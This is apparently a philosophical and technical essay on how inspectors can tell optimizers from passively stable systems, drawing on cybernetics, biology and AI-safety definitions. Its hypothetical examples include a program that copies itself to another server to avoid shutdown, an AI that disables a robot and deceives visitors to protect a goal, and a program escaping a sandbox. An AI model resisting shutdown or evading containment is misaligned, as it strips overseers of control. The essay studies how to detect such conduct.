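Some people would defend the verdict on the chess engine. They can appeal to a distinction the philosopher Hans Jonas drew in 1953 between serving a purpose and having one. Ten years earlier, the founders of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, had argued that a feedback mechanism has a goal, which is to keep some quantity within a range. Jonas answered that such a mechanism only serves goals that belong to something else. A thermostat serves people who want a warm room, but it makes no difference to the thermostat whether the room is warm.

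Mossio and Bich develop this into a distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic purpose. On their account, an organism's basic goal is its own continued existence, which its activity helps to secure, while an artefact's goal belongs to its designer or user. They think it "highly unlikely" that anything outside biology realises closure, which would mean that present machines have only extrinsic goals.

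Hinrichs and colleagues also argue that a simulated cell has nothing to lose, however accurately the program reproduces the structure of a real one. A real cell falls apart if it stops working, so something is at stake for it, but somebody can suspend a simulation for a year and then resume it without harm. They apply the same standard to programs that copy themselves inside a computer, and put the physical closure of these programs at zero even though they can pass on inherited changes.

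Frozen embryos are a problem for the argument about pausing. Clinics keep human embryos frozen for years, and some later develop normally. Being suspended does not seem to have removed whatever stake living things have in their own survival. A defender could reply that the embryo has to repair and rebuild itself once it thaws. That is true, but then the stake depends on the rebuilding rather than on being impossible to pause.

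The argument also has no bearing on whether a system steers toward an outcome. If someone pauses a game against a chess engine and resumes it the next day, the engine still picks moves that lead to a win. Whether anything is at stake for the engine may matter a great deal to whether it has interests, but the engine will beat its opponent either way.

Those who hold that pursuing a goal needs no self-production can cite the homing missile, which corrects its course toward an aircraft and destroys itself on arrival, and the worker honeybee, which usually dies after stinging a mammal. Garson notes that bee stingers do not help to keep themselves in existence, so he thinks a theory of function based on persistence also has to mention reproduction. Some defenders of such a theory reply that the self-maintaining system in these cases is the lineage rather than the individual bee. That may save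 the theory of function, but the individual bee still picks out the target and flies at it.

Definitions of optimizers from AI research don't require an optimizer to maintain itself, though researchers give little argument for leaving this out. Neither Hubinger and colleagues' definition nor Flint's depends on who built the system or who maintains it.

Much of the disagreement is about what a theory of goals should explain. Jonas and his successors want to know what makes a goal belong to a system. A safety team wants to know whether a system will find an unforeseen route to some outcome, and a goal given to the system from outside can be as dangerous in that respect as one of its own.

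The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic purpose also leaves out the case that a test for optimizers most needs to detect. Filan worried about a controller that earns high reward in training but chooses actions by some other measure. Neither its designer nor its users wanted that measure maximized, so the goal did not come from them. The controller did not acquire it by maintaining itself either. The goal arose as a side effect of training, so a theory that recognises only the goals of self-maintaining systems and those of designers and users cannot account for it.

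### Autonomy, goals and agency as separate conditions

López-Díaz and Gershenson avoid some of these problems by separating agency into four conditions. They describe how a system can seem to meet each condition without actually meeting it.

| Condition | What it requires | What can be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system produces and maintains the constraints it needs to continue | Order that depends on constraints from outside, as in a whirlpool |
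| Goal-directedness | The system tends toward states that keep it viable, and compensates for disturbances | A goal set by somebody else, or simply settling into equilibrium |
| Agency | The system adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in the light of possible futures, using a structure it produces itself | Fixed feedback on variables that somebody else chose |
| Open-endedness | The system can change which variables, actions and standards matter to it | Adjusting parameters within a fixed set of possibilities |

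López-Díaz and Gershenson allow a system to meet some of these conditions without the others, so the conditions don't form a fixed sequence. They put machines with externally set goals in a separate category, off the main biological route. Viruses are another side case. A virus on its own does not rebuild the constraints it needs, so it is not autonomous, but inside a host it takes part in processes that look much like agency and have large effects. We can therefore infer little from a system's lack of autonomy about how much it can change its surroundings. The virus seems a useful comparison for software, which also depends on a host for everything it does.

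They call a system goal-directed only if its goal concerns its own viability. A chess engine that reliably wins is not goal-directed in this sense, but it can still be called an optimizer, since an optimizer can steer toward any goal.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose ways to measure these conditions, which they describe as preliminary. One is a semantic closure index. It concerns a system's "interpreters", the parts that turn signals into effects, such as the molecules that read a gene. Each interpreter $i$ gets a weight $W(i)$ for its importance to the system's survival. The index is the weighted share of interpreters that the system itself maintains and that make a real difference:

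$$\text{SCI} = \frac{\sum_i W(i)\,\chi_{\text{internal}}(i)\,\chi_{\text{functional}}(i)}{\sum_i W(i)}$$

Here $\chi_{\text{internal}}$ is 1 if processes inside the system maintain the interpreter and 0 if not, and $\chi_{\text{functional}}$ is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the system's sensing and control. A robot with four equally important interpreters that could rebuild one of them would score a quarter. To test whether a part is internal, they suggest interrupting it and watching whether the system restores, replaces or works around it. A closure claim becomes weaker if the experimenter has to supply the part. A chess engine whose operator reloads the parameters from a backup would get no credit for the repair.

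A second measurement is more useful for finding optimizers. It looks for internal variables that are about the future, and it has two parts:

$$(G_{\text{pred}},\, G_{\text{int}}), \qquad G_{\text{pred}} = \mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}_1$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ is the error in predicting the system's future viability from its surroundings and its immediate reactions, and $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the error when the predictor can also use the internal variables. $G_{\text{int}}$ is how much more disrupting those variables harms the system's ability to act to stay viable than equally severe damage elsewhere does. Both the drop from $\mathcal{L}_0$ to $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $G_{\text{int}}$ matter, because variables that improve the prediction but have no influence may only accompany the behaviour, and variables with influence but no relation to the future may belong to ordinary feedback.

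López-Díaz and Gershenson designed this procedure for organisms, but little in it requires a body. If one measured wins instead of survival, a chess engine that looks ahead would probably score well on both measures, and a word filter would not. Someone who cares only about steering can therefore use the part of their theory that identifies planning without the part that requires self-production.

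They argue that present AI lacks autonomy and, in their sense, agency, because a trained language model on its own does not make or maintain its hardware, energy supply, training, sensors or standards of success. In their view, the model may become very skilled, and may even optimize policies, without success meaning anything to it.

They do not rule out artificial agents. Closure depends on how a system is organised, so in principle a system made of any material could have it. A language model could become part of a larger system that has a body, maintains its own sensors and rebuilds the constraints it needs. The agent would then be the whole system, not the model. They also warn that a system that makes other things does not necessarily make itself, since a factory can build robots without being autonomous.

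This position is more careful than saying that machines cannot have goals. "It is not an agent" here means that the system does not produce the organisation that does its planning. The system might still plan, so the position should not reassure a safety team.

### Staying in operation as a means

An AI system might also try to keep itself running for a reason unrelated to closure. Suppose a program must buy a plane ticket as soon as the price drops below a certain amount, and it learns that its server will shut down tonight. If it can plan broadly enough, it may copy itself to another server so that it can still buy the ticket. AI safety researchers call this instrumental self-preservation, because it serves as a means to some other goal.

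A cell's self-maintenance is different because it doesn't require a plan that includes survival as a step. The cell's parts decay and other parts rebuild them, and without this rebuilding the cell would soon cease to exist. This kind of maintenance constitutes the system. The ticket program, by contrast, would still exist for the rest of the evening if it made no attempt to save itself.

A chess engine usually protects its queen because the queen helps it win, but it gives the queen up when a sacrifice wins faster. A system that preserves itself only as a means to a goal should treat itself the same way. If another program could buy the ticket just as well, or if shutting down somehow made the ticket cheaper, the system would no longer have a reason to keep running. An inspector could vary these circumstances in a controlled test and see whether the system stops trying to preserve itself.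 If it stops, it was probably preserving itself to achieve a goal. If it continues, it may value its survival for its own sake, or it may have learned a fixed habit.

Even if a program has no metabolism and nothing is at stake for it, it may still resist being switched off. The ticket program's reason to resist comes from its task. Keeping these two kinds of self-maintenance apart prevents the mistake of inferring from a program's lack of metabolism that it will not resist.

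An optimizer does not have to preserve itself. The chess engine makes no attempt to stay switched on, because it chooses only among chess moves, and none of them affects its power supply. Staying in operation also does not prove that a system has a goal. Many computers contain a watchdog timer, a simple circuit that keeps a program running reliably by following one fixed rule, which is to restart the machine when the program stops responding.

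One system could also combine the two kinds of self-maintenance. A robot that learned to repair its joints and replace its batteries so that it could continue a task would be preserving itself as a means. The more of its parts it learned to rebuild, the closer it would come to closure. It would also need parts that detect damage and switch it from working to repairing, which closure alone does not provide.

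## What separates control from passive stability?

A robot that detects a broken joint and switches from working to repairing itself is exercising control. A weighted buoy also recovers when a wave tips it, but it is only passively stable. If control is better evidence of a goal than stability, an inspector needs a way to tell the two apart.

In an early proposal, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. They also classed a soaring bird as passive, because it only directs energy that stays in the air around it. They divided only active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless, so a bird that soars toward a carcass on purpose doesn't fit their scheme. They admitted that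 each division is based on one interesting feature, chosen somewhat arbitrarily.

Whether a system supplies its own energy is a poor guide to whether it steers. A paraffin heater left burning is active because its heat comes from its own fuel, but it steers nothing and keeps heating however hot the room gets. A valve in a water pipe is passive because a pump drives the water, yet the valve determines where the water goes. The classification can even depend on whether a device is plugged in. A laptop running a chess engine supplies its own energy on battery, while on mains power the energy seems to come from the socket, although the engine plays the same moves in both cases.

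Looking for the part that uses the most energy could also lead an inspector away from the controller. Moving a switch takes much less energy than running a motor, as Bechtel and Bich (2024) point out in *Organisms Need Mechanisms; Mechanisms Need Organisms*. The early cyberneticists came to a similar view of control. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, which looks back on how the field began, calls energy "immaterial" to the problem because information is what travels around a control circuit.

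### Signals from the goal

Rosenblueth and his co-authors gave purpose more weight than energy. They called active behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed toward a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else in space or time. In this sense, they did not think all machines have purposes. A clock runs in an orderly way and its designer had a purpose, but the clock does not move toward a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because reaching the target is part of how it works.

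Unlike the clock, the torpedo has negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the object's course by reducing the gap between where it is and where it should be. Feedback does not guarantee success. If a machine that follows a moving light turns too sharply, it overshoots, gets an even stronger signal to turn back, and overshoots further the other way until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. A system's failure to reach a target is therefore only weak evidence that it has no target.

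Checking for feedback classifies the easy cases correctly, since neither a bottle cap nor a heater left burning gets any signal from a goal. It is less reliable for systems that plan first and act later. A snake can strike at a frog too fast to correct the movement by sight. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time. These statements are consistent if seeing the frog beforehand counts as the signal. But checking only for corrections during the action would miss both the snake and a program that searches for the best route and then follows it without monitoring its progress. Such a program is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

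### Stability without a controller

Biologists often use "regulation" for anything that counteracts a disturbance. In *Biological regulation*, Bich, Mossio and colleagues object that this groups very different things together. A chemical mixture at equilibrium shifts to offset an imposed change, and so does the machinery that turns a cell's genes on and off. They trace the confusion to a habit of noting that a system has adjusted without asking how. They separate dynamic stability from regulation and treat simple negative feedback as a sophisticated form of dynamic stability.

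In dynamic stability, a whole network returns to a steady state through the direct couplings between its parts, and no part is dedicated to the task. An example is the chemoton, a hypothetical minimal cell devised by the chemical engineer Tibor Gánti. It consists of three chemical cycles, which run its metabolism, copy a template molecule and build its membrane. The cycles depend on one another's products, so their rates are linked. If food runs short, metabolism slows down and the other two cycles get less material, so they slow down too. The chemoton settles at a new pace without any part of it detecting the shortage.

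Something similar can happen to a website with too many visitors. Pages load slowly, some people give up, and traffic falls. The site recovers, although nobody built a part to make that happen.

Negative feedback inside a cell looks more like control. In a typical case, a chain of reactions turns a substance $A$ into a final product $N$, and an enzyme $E$ speeds up the first step:

$$A \xrightarrow{\;E\;} B \longrightarrow \cdots \longrightarrow N$$

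$N$ can also bind to the enzyme $E$ and make it less active, so the cell produces less $N$ when $N$ accumulates and more when it runs low. Many biologists call this regulation. Bich and colleagues do not, because the amount of $N$ directly sets the enzyme's activity, which sets the amount of $N$, and the loop has no separate controller. They concede that this is a borderline case.

### Five conditions for regulation

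Regulation, in their sense, needs a dedicated subsystem $R$ that acts on $C$, the basic processes that build and maintain the organism. They set five conditions:

1. The organism produces $R$ itself.
2. $R$ is dynamically decoupled from $C$, which means that it works at its own rate and that its activity does not depend on how fast $C$ produces it.
3. A specific change inside or outside the organism activates $R$, rather than a change in how much of $R$ there is.
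4. The function of $R$ is to switch $C$ between different regimes that are available to the organism.
5. The new regime copes with the new conditions, so that the organism can respond to a wider range of disturbances.

The first worked example is chemotaxis, in which a bacterium swims toward some chemicals and away from others. It swims by rotating its flagella, long filaments driven by tiny motors. When the motors turn counter-clockwise, the bacterium runs forward, and when they turn clockwise, it tumbles and changes direction.

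A protein called CheY connects the motors to receptors that react to chemicals outside the cell. When a change in the surroundings activates a receptor, CheY gains a phosphate group, which makes it detach from the receptor and bind to a switch protein in the motor. The motor then reverses and the bacterium tumbles.

Here, "decoupled" means that the signal steers the cell by changing the state of existing CheY molecules, not their number. The response depends on how CheY and the receptors are built and on what triggered them. In the loop with $N$, by contrast, the amount of $N$ is itself the signal. Decoupled parts still depend on the rest of the cell, because metabolism builds the receptors, CheY and the motors and supplies their energy.

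The second example is the lac operon, a group of bacterial genes for digesting the sugar lactose. One protein blocks the genes unless lactose is present. Another helps the cell start reading them, but only when glucose, a more efficient fuel, is absent. The cell therefore makes the enzymes for lactose only if it has lactose and no glucose. The number of copies of the blocking protein stays stable at about four per cell, so it cannot signal which sugar is available.

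The lac operon meets all five conditions, yet a programmer could write its rule in one line, and it doesn't compare alternatives or predict anything. Regulation in this sense requires more than passive stability, but it doesn't require the search that Hubinger and colleagues use to define an optimizer.

The examples also show that a constant temperature or speed does not distinguish control from passive stability, since passive networks can hold a quantity steady and regulation usually produces a change, such as a new swimming direction or a different diet. A dedicated switch is also faster in a large system. Without one, a response has to spread through many local interactions, which takes longer as the network grows.

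### Mechanisms that act on other mechanisms

*Organization needs organization* (Bich and Bechtel, 2022) connects this theory of regulation with Winning and Bechtel's earlier account of control. The paper distinguishes production mechanisms from control mechanisms. Production mechanisms do an organism's basic work, such as building proteins or moving a limb, and control mechanisms determine whether and how they operate.

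Control is possible because some constraints are flexible. Many of a mechanism's constraints never change, but others can take two or more positions, like the switch on a lamp. A control mechanism measures something and changes a flexible constraint in another mechanism. In Bich and Bechtel's terms, it has sensory constraints, which the measured quantity alters, and effector constraints, which act on the controlled mechanism.

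An old-fashioned thermostat shows both. It contains a coil made of two metals, and the outer one expands more when the air warms. The coil then curls away from an electrical contact and breaks the furnace's circuit. To reconcile this change of shape with the idea that a constraint stays unchanged while it works, Bechtel and Bich distinguish what the coil is from the form it takes at a given moment. The manufacturer fixed the two metals and the position of the contact, which determine what the thermostat can measure, while the air determines only the coil's present curvature.

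A controller often measures a stand-in for what matters. According to Bich and Bechtel, the protein that blocks the lactose genes responds to allolactose, a substance that usually appears when lactose does. The other protein responds to a molecule that cells make when glucose is absent. A controller can therefore work exactly as built and still produce the wrong result if the stand-in does not match the real thing.

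Several controllers can also act on one production mechanism, as the two proteins do on the lactose genes, and controllers can control one another in loops. Bich and Bechtel argue that organisms mostly work this way, with no single controller at the top. A top controller would need all the relevant information and would have to work out compatible instructions for every part, which is hard even in human institutions. They think evolution more likely added controllers one at a time. A search inside a machine for the one component that contains its goal could fail because many components share control.

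This account is easier to apply to machines than the five conditions are, because a control mechanism need not belong to something that builds itself. James Watt's governor for the steam engine has arms that swing outward as the engine speeds up, which partly closes the steam valve. Bich and Bechtel count this as control but deny that it makes the engine autonomous, since the engine still cannot build or repair itself.

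### What carries over to machines

Nearly all software fails the first of the five conditions, because people write and install the monitoring programs. A coding agent that wrote its own script to watch for crashes would come closer to meeting it, but it would still run on hardware that others made and maintain. Requiring this condition would wrongly exclude chess engines, just as requiring closure of constraints did.

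The fifth condition applies to machines only if some other outcome replaces survival. An organism copes with new conditions if it stays alive, but for a machine the inspector has to choose an outcome, such as a warm room, before asking whether the new regime achieves it. The inspector therefore has to assume the goal that the test was supposed to find.

The other three conditions can be checked without knowing the goal:

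- **A specific trigger.** The inspector can give the sensor a false reading. A warm hand held around a thermostat turns the furnace off in a cold room. The overloaded website has no sensor to fool, and its load falls only if visitors really leave.
- **Decoupling.** Software has no concentrations, so the question becomes whether the response depends on what a part detects and how it is built, or simply on how much is flowing through the system. Removing the part can help to answer this. A furnace still burns without its thermostat, but a chemoton that lost one of its cycles would stop working altogether.
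- **Switching.** The inspector can record which mode the system is in and see whether it changes when the trigger appears.

Machines pass these checks more easily than cells do. A cell makes its regulators from the same materials and by the same processes as its other parts, so it needs a special arrangement to make their activity independent of those processes. Engineers buy sensors and switches separately and wire them in, so almost any of them counts as decoupled. Even the watchdog timer passes all three checks, so labeling every passing system an optimizer would produce false positives.

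Trained networks present the opposite difficulty, because nobody designed a separate regulator for them and whatever steering they do may be spread across many parameters. The frozen chess engine can search for a win even though it has no obvious division between a regulating part and a regulated part. Bich and colleagues note that separate functional modules are hard to identify even in bacteria, so they define decoupling by how the parts operate rather than by their boundaries. An inspector who fails to find a regulator in a network has therefore learned little about whether the network steers.

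### How much of itself can a system change?

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, classify AI controllers by what they can alter about themselves while running. They consider four things, written together as

$$q(t) = \{\theta(t),\ \alpha(t),\ c(t),\ \zeta(t)\}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the controller's parameters, $\alpha$ for the control strategy in use, $c$ for the way its components are connected, and $\zeta$ for its objective. Agency, by their definition, is authority over some of these during operation. Each of their five levels includes the powers of the levels below it.

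| Level | What the system can change while running | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: it follows a fixed control law or a predefined switching rule | A cruise control with fixed settings |
| 2 | Its parameters and internal memory | A controller that retunes itself |
| 3 | Which ready-made strategy or tool it uses | A robot that calls a route planner when it expects a large error |
| 4 | How its components are connected | A controller that adds a planning module to its own workflow |
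| 5 | Its objective and the design of its controller | A system that replaces its task with another |

Eslami and Yu distinguish agency from autonomy, by which they mean acting without outside intervention. A system with a fixed control law can be fully autonomous in this sense and have no agency. The biologists use "autonomy" differently, to mean self-production.

These levels measure self-modification, not steering toward a goal, so a low level doesn't show that a system is passive. The chess engine with frozen parameters is at Level 1 because nothing in $q$ changes while it plays. The filter that retunes its blocking rule is at Level 2, even if it only adjusts a threshold slightly.

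The line between Levels 1 and 3 is also hard to draw. Both can involve switching, but at Level 1 somebody is supposed to have specified the switching in advance, while at Level 3 the system is supposed to generate it. Yet in Eslami and Yu's simulation of Level 3, the system changes from one control law to another when a variable crosses a threshold, which is also how a thermostat works. The thermostat is at Level 3 if "furnace on" and "furnace off" are two strategies and at Level 1 if they are two outputs of one fixed law, and nothing about the thermostat determines which description is right.

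A system that can change more of itself may even steer worse. Eslami and Yu derive a condition under which a controller that adapts, switches and acts with a delay will still settle down. In the version they use for their simulation, it is enough that

$$\lambda = \gamma - L_\theta\,\rho - \beta\,\bar{\tau} - \frac{\ln \nu}{\tau_a} > 0$$

Here $\gamma$ is how quickly disturbances die out when the controller doesn't change. The next three terms measure how much stability is lost to adapting at rate $\rho$, to a delay of up to $\bar{\tau}$, and to switching once every $\tau_a$ seconds on average. The constants $L_\theta$, $\beta$ and $\nu$ determine how much each matters. In the stable example, the system adapted slowly and switched about every four seconds, which gave $\lambda = 0.217$. In the unstable example, it adapted and switched much faster and had longer delays, which lowered $\lambda$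 to $-4.662$. The system went out of control even though both of its control laws were stable when used alone.

The levels are more useful for judging how long a verdict will stay accurate. An inspector who establishes what rule a Level 1 system follows can expect it to follow the same rule next month, provided nobody replaces it. A Level 5 system may have a different objective by then.

### Whose goal does a controller serve?

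Control is evidence of an optimizer but not proof of one, because a control mechanism may only be carrying out its designer's plan. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, whom Bich and colleagues quote, defined control as bringing a system from whatever state it is in "to the state we desire it to be". In an engineered system, "we" usually refers to people outside it. The designer of a watchdog timer worked out that restarting an unresponsive program usually helps. The timer only applies that conclusion, so, like a bottle cap, it serves a purpose its designer chose without doing any optimizing itself.

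A stored target does not reliably distinguish control from passive stability either. *Glycemia Regulation* (Bich, Mossio and Soto, 2020) examines the standard model of a feedback loop, which has five components: something that sets the normal range, a sensor, a detector that compares the reading with the range, a controller that chooses a response, and an effector that carries it out. In a thermostat, a dial sets the range. In the human body, the pancreas senses blood sugar and releases hormones, and the liver and muscles respond to them, but it is debatable whether any particular part records the normal range. A system can thus regulate a quantity without an identifiable record of the target. Where there is a record, such as a dial, it shows what somebody wanted, but not whether the machine could find another way to achieve it.

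Bich, Mossio and Soto add that an organism keeps a quantity stable only as far as this helps it stay alive, so it may behave differently when circumstances change. An ordinary thermostat makes no such adjustment. If someone rewired its furnace to cool the room, it would keep switching the furnace on as the room got colder.

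## Does recovery from disturbance reveal an optimizer?

A tipped buoy rights itself, and a thermostat brings a room back to its set temperature after someone opens a window. Both systems undo a disturbance without help, but only the thermostat has a part dedicated to doing so. In 2020, Alex Flint based a definition of optimization on this kind of recovery, without specifying how the system recovers.

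*The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so if disturbed on the way. Mathematicians who study dynamical systems, whose states change over time by fixed rules, call such a target set an attractor. Flint looks at how the system responds to interference before it reaches the target set, rather than at how improbable the final outcome is, as Yudkowsky had.

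The clause about disturbance adds little logically, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin only gives it a new starting point, from which it would have reached the target anyway. But the clause is useful in practice, because an inspector can disturb the system and watch whether it still reaches the target.

### A square root that corrects itself

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by looking for the lowest point of

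$$f(x) = (x^2-2)^2$$

which is zero when $x^2 = 2$ and positive otherwise. The program stores a current estimate, works out the slope of $f$ at that point, and takes a small step downhill. The slope is $4x(x^2-2)$, so with a step size of $s$ the new estimate is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - s \cdot 4x(x^2-2)$$

Flint sets $s$ to 0.001, and the program then needs more than a thousand steps. With $s = 0.05$ the same thing happens quickly enough to follow by hand. Suppose the program starts at 1 and somebody overwrites its estimate with 2 after the third step:

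| Step | Estimate | Slope | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | −4.000 | 1.200 |
| 2 | 1.200 | −2.688 | 1.334 |
| 3 | 1.334 | −1.171 | 1.393 |
| 4 (estimate overwritten) | 2.000 | 16.000 | 1.200 |
| 5 | 1.200 | −2.688 | 1.334 |
| 6 | 1.334 | −1.171 | 1.393 |
| 7 | 1.393 | −0.333 | 1.410 |
| 8 | 1.410 | −0.074 | 1.413 |

The true value is about 1.4142. The interference added three steps but did not change the value the program was approaching. Flint points out that this is unusual for software. If someone overwrote a variable in a web server while it was answering a request, the change would probably do nothing, crash the server or produce a wrong answer.

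Flint also writes that the first estimate can be any number, which is slightly too broad. At zero the slope is zero, so the program stops there. A small negative estimate leads to $-\sqrt{2}$. With Flint's step size, an estimate beyond about 22.4 in either direction makes the program overshoot by more each time, and the estimates grow without limit. The program also can't recover from changes to its code. A claim that a system recovers from disturbance is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which disturbances and how large.

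### Why the cap fails and the ball passes

The bottle cap was a problem for earlier definitions of an optimizer because it keeps water in a small region. Flint gives two reasons why a capped bottle is not an optimizing system. First, the basin and the target set are both the set of arrangements with all the water inside the bottle, so the system does not move from a larger set into a smaller one. Second, a water molecule taken out of the bottle has no tendency to return.

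The second reason matters more, because a critic can avoid the first by defining the basin more widely, to include arrangements with some water outside the bottle. The target set is then smaller than the basin, but the capped bottle still doesn't count as an optimizer because water that has escaped doesn't return. A sandbox that only blocks exits fails for the same reason, since it doesn't bring back a program that has already got out.

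A ball in a valley passes the recovery test. It ends up at the bottom wherever on the slopes it starts, even if someone shoves it or moves it elsewhere in the valley along the way. Billiard balls in motion fail, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. Flint says a satellite also fails, because after a push it settles into a new orbit instead of returning to the old one.

Flint accepts this result for the ball, but it means the definition includes many passive constraints while excluding the bottle cap. A marble released anywhere inside a funnel's rim rolls to the spout, and does so again if someone lifts it back up the side. The funnel meets the definition because its sides slope, though it is as rigid as a bottle cap and has no more of a goal.

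### Adding a robot to the ball

Flint answers that optimization comes in degrees. Suppose a robot stands in the valley with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. The basin and the target are the same as before, but if someone puts a barrier across the slope, the robot will lift the ball over it, whereas gravity alone would leave the ball resting against it. Robustness, the first of Flint's three measures, is how many kinds of disturbance a system can undergo, and how large they can be, without changing where it is heading.

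The number of different kinds of disturbance a system can recover from seems more informative than the size of the disturbances. A heavy ball in a deep valley might recover from a harder shove than a clumsy robot could, but every shove it recovers from is of the same kind.

The robot also brings new weaknesses. Changing one bit of its memory could disable it, while few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling. Another small change, reversing a sign in its code, could make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley instead of the lowest. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target and leave it equally robust. Changing where a ball settles in an ordinary valley would require moving a lot of earth. A tree is somewhere in between, because giving its leaves a new shape would mean altering the genetic code in all its cells at once.

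The remaining measure is duality, which is how far the part that optimizes can be separated from the part it optimizes. A robot moving a vase has high duality. The system withstands changes to the vase well and changes to the robot badly. A tree has no duality. It will grow back from a stump, but no separate part of it does the optimizing. Flint rejects natural selection as that part because it produced the tree but does not drive this particular tree's growth, and he rejects DNA because it can do nothing without the cells that read it.

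Of the three, retargetability comes closest to capturing the difference between a funnel and a robot, but it can produce both false positives and false negatives. A marble run with a light hinged gate is passive, yet a tiny movement of the gate can switch every marble from the left-hand cup to the right-hand one. In a trained network that does have a target, small changes may cause only malfunctions, because the steering may be spread over many parameters.

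Duality has a similar weakness. A well-built AI system might run on several servers and keep working after losing any one of them. If we looked for the optimizing part by finding where small damage stops everything, we would mistake those servers for passive surroundings.

### Which part is the optimizer?

All these verdicts are about whole systems. The ball and its valley together are an optimizing system, and so are the robot, the ball and the valley together. This is deliberate, because Flint thinks that the word "optimizer" assumes a split between an engine and the thing it works on, and that many systems have no such split.

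Filan's example of the liver shows one consequence of this. A person working for money, together with the rest of the economy, is an optimizing system whose target is a high bank balance, since the person will get around many obstacles to earning money. The liver is necessary for this, but Flint holds that the question of whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing has no answer in general, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Flint recommends asking only whether the overall system optimizes instead.

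That resolves the paradox about the liver, but it doesn't much help a safety team that has to approve a component, such as a new planning module. The team needs to know whether the module itself is an optimizer. They can't learn this from the fact that the company, its customers and the module together tend toward higher revenue, because the company would tend toward higher revenue without the module too.

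One fix is to count a component as an optimizer for a target if adding it to its surroundings turns them into an optimizing system for that target. This works for the robot that lifts balls over barriers, but it also counts any necessary part that was missing. Putting a working liver into a person who lacks one restores a system that pursues money, so the liver again counts as an optimizer of income, by much the same comparison that caused the original problem.

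The definition works better when the inspector redraws the system around the component and chooses a target close to it. If the surroundings are the blood and the target is its normal composition, the liver counts as an optimizer, because it brings the blood back toward normal after a meal or a drink. If the target is the bank balance and the person's behaviour is held fixed, the liver doesn't count, because it does nothing to correct a loss. Filan would probably accept both conclusions. But the inspector again has to assume the target in advance.

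### Goals that leave nothing to recover

A capable AI could have the sole goal of keeping a chess set in its present position for as long as possible, and no goal at all once somebody moves a piece. It might lock the door, distract visitors or disable a cleaning robot. But its target set is the same as its basin, and it does not put a displaced piece back. Flint excludes the bottle cap for these same two reasons, so the definition gives a false negative for this AI.

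The AI can still count as an optimizer if the description of a state includes where the people in the room are. Then "a visitor is reaching for the queen" and "nobody is near the board" are different states, and the AI moves the situation from the first toward the second. Its basin is then larger than its target, and it recovers from threats even though it does not recover from losses. An inspector should therefore disturb what surrounds a protected state as well as the state itself.

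Systems that get their answer in a single step cause a different problem. A program could find the minimum of $(x^2-2)^2$ by algebra, setting the slope $4x(x^2-2)$ to zero, solving for $x$, and keeping the positive solution that minimizes the function. It has no running estimate to overwrite, and if someone changes a number halfway through the algebra, the answer comes out wrong. Yet it solves the same problem as the program that corrects itself, and faster.

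One could use Skalse's distinction to argue that this program only solves a mathematical problem and doesn't steer anything, but that argument is weaker if a machine acts on the answer. A gun that calculates the best angle once and then fires is steering a shell toward a target, even though, like the striking snake, it makes no corrections on the way.

This matters for neural networks, many of which turn an input into an output in one pass. Flint gives a one-pass network that recognizes faces as an example of an AI system that is not an optimizing system, which seems right. A network with the same design can also choose chess moves. It has nothing to recover from within a single move, but if someone shifted a piece during a game, it would keep playing toward a win from the new position. An inspector who tested only single passes would conclude that it, like the face recognizer, is not an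 optimizing system.

### Choosing the states

The definition compares the sizes of two sets, and those sizes depend on what counts as a state. If $B$ is the basin and $T$ the target set, a natural way to express how much smaller the target is would be

$$\log_2 \frac{|B|}{|T|}$$

Now add $k$ dummy variables to the description, each of which can be 0 or 1, and let the system reset all of them to 0 at every step. The basin becomes $2^k$ times as large and the target set stays the same size:

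$$\log_2 \frac{2^k\,|B|}{|T|} = \log_2 \frac{|B|}{|T|} + k$$

Any system that already has an attractor can look like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. An ordinary program that only sets a 64-bit variable to zero, repeatedly, scores 64 bits of optimization, while a person who plans carefully and hits a one-in-a-million target scores about 20.

Flint partly answers this by requiring that the analysis cover physical systems, down to the atoms of the computer, so that nobody can invent extra dimensions. This creates a new difficulty because, as far as physicists know, the basic laws never merge two different states of an isolated system into one. A complete description therefore has as many end states as starting states. The ball reaches the bottom of the valley by turning its motion into heat, and the differences between its starting points remain in how the molecules in the grass move. The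 target set is smaller than the basin only if the description leaves out the heat. Choosing the simplest adequate description would help, but people can disagree about which one that is.

The choice of target and boundary matters just as much. A satellite without thrusters in low orbit does not return to its old orbit after a push. Thin air slows it down, and over the years nearly every such satellite burns up in the atmosphere or falls to the ground as scrap. If that outcome is the target, the satellite and the Earth together are an optimizing system, and the air moves the satellite toward the target. If the satellite has thrusters and the target is its assigned orbit, it is also an optimizing system, but the air is now the disturbance.

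*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) generalizes this complaint. It argues that for nearly all systems that turn inputs into outputs, whether they are meaningfully goal-directed depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. A rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, an attempt to make Flint's idea precise, defines optimizing a system as reducing the number of bits needed to describe its state in a particular code. The code serves as the reference point, so whoever picks it decides which states have short descriptions and therefore count as targets.

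This is more of a problem for a theory of goals than for an inspection. A bank that tests a trading program already knows which outcomes it fears, such as money leaving certain accounts, and can check whether the program returns to them after someone blocks its first attempt. Once the bank has specified the outcomes, whether the program returns to them is a matter of fact. The check can still miss a target that nobody thought to list.

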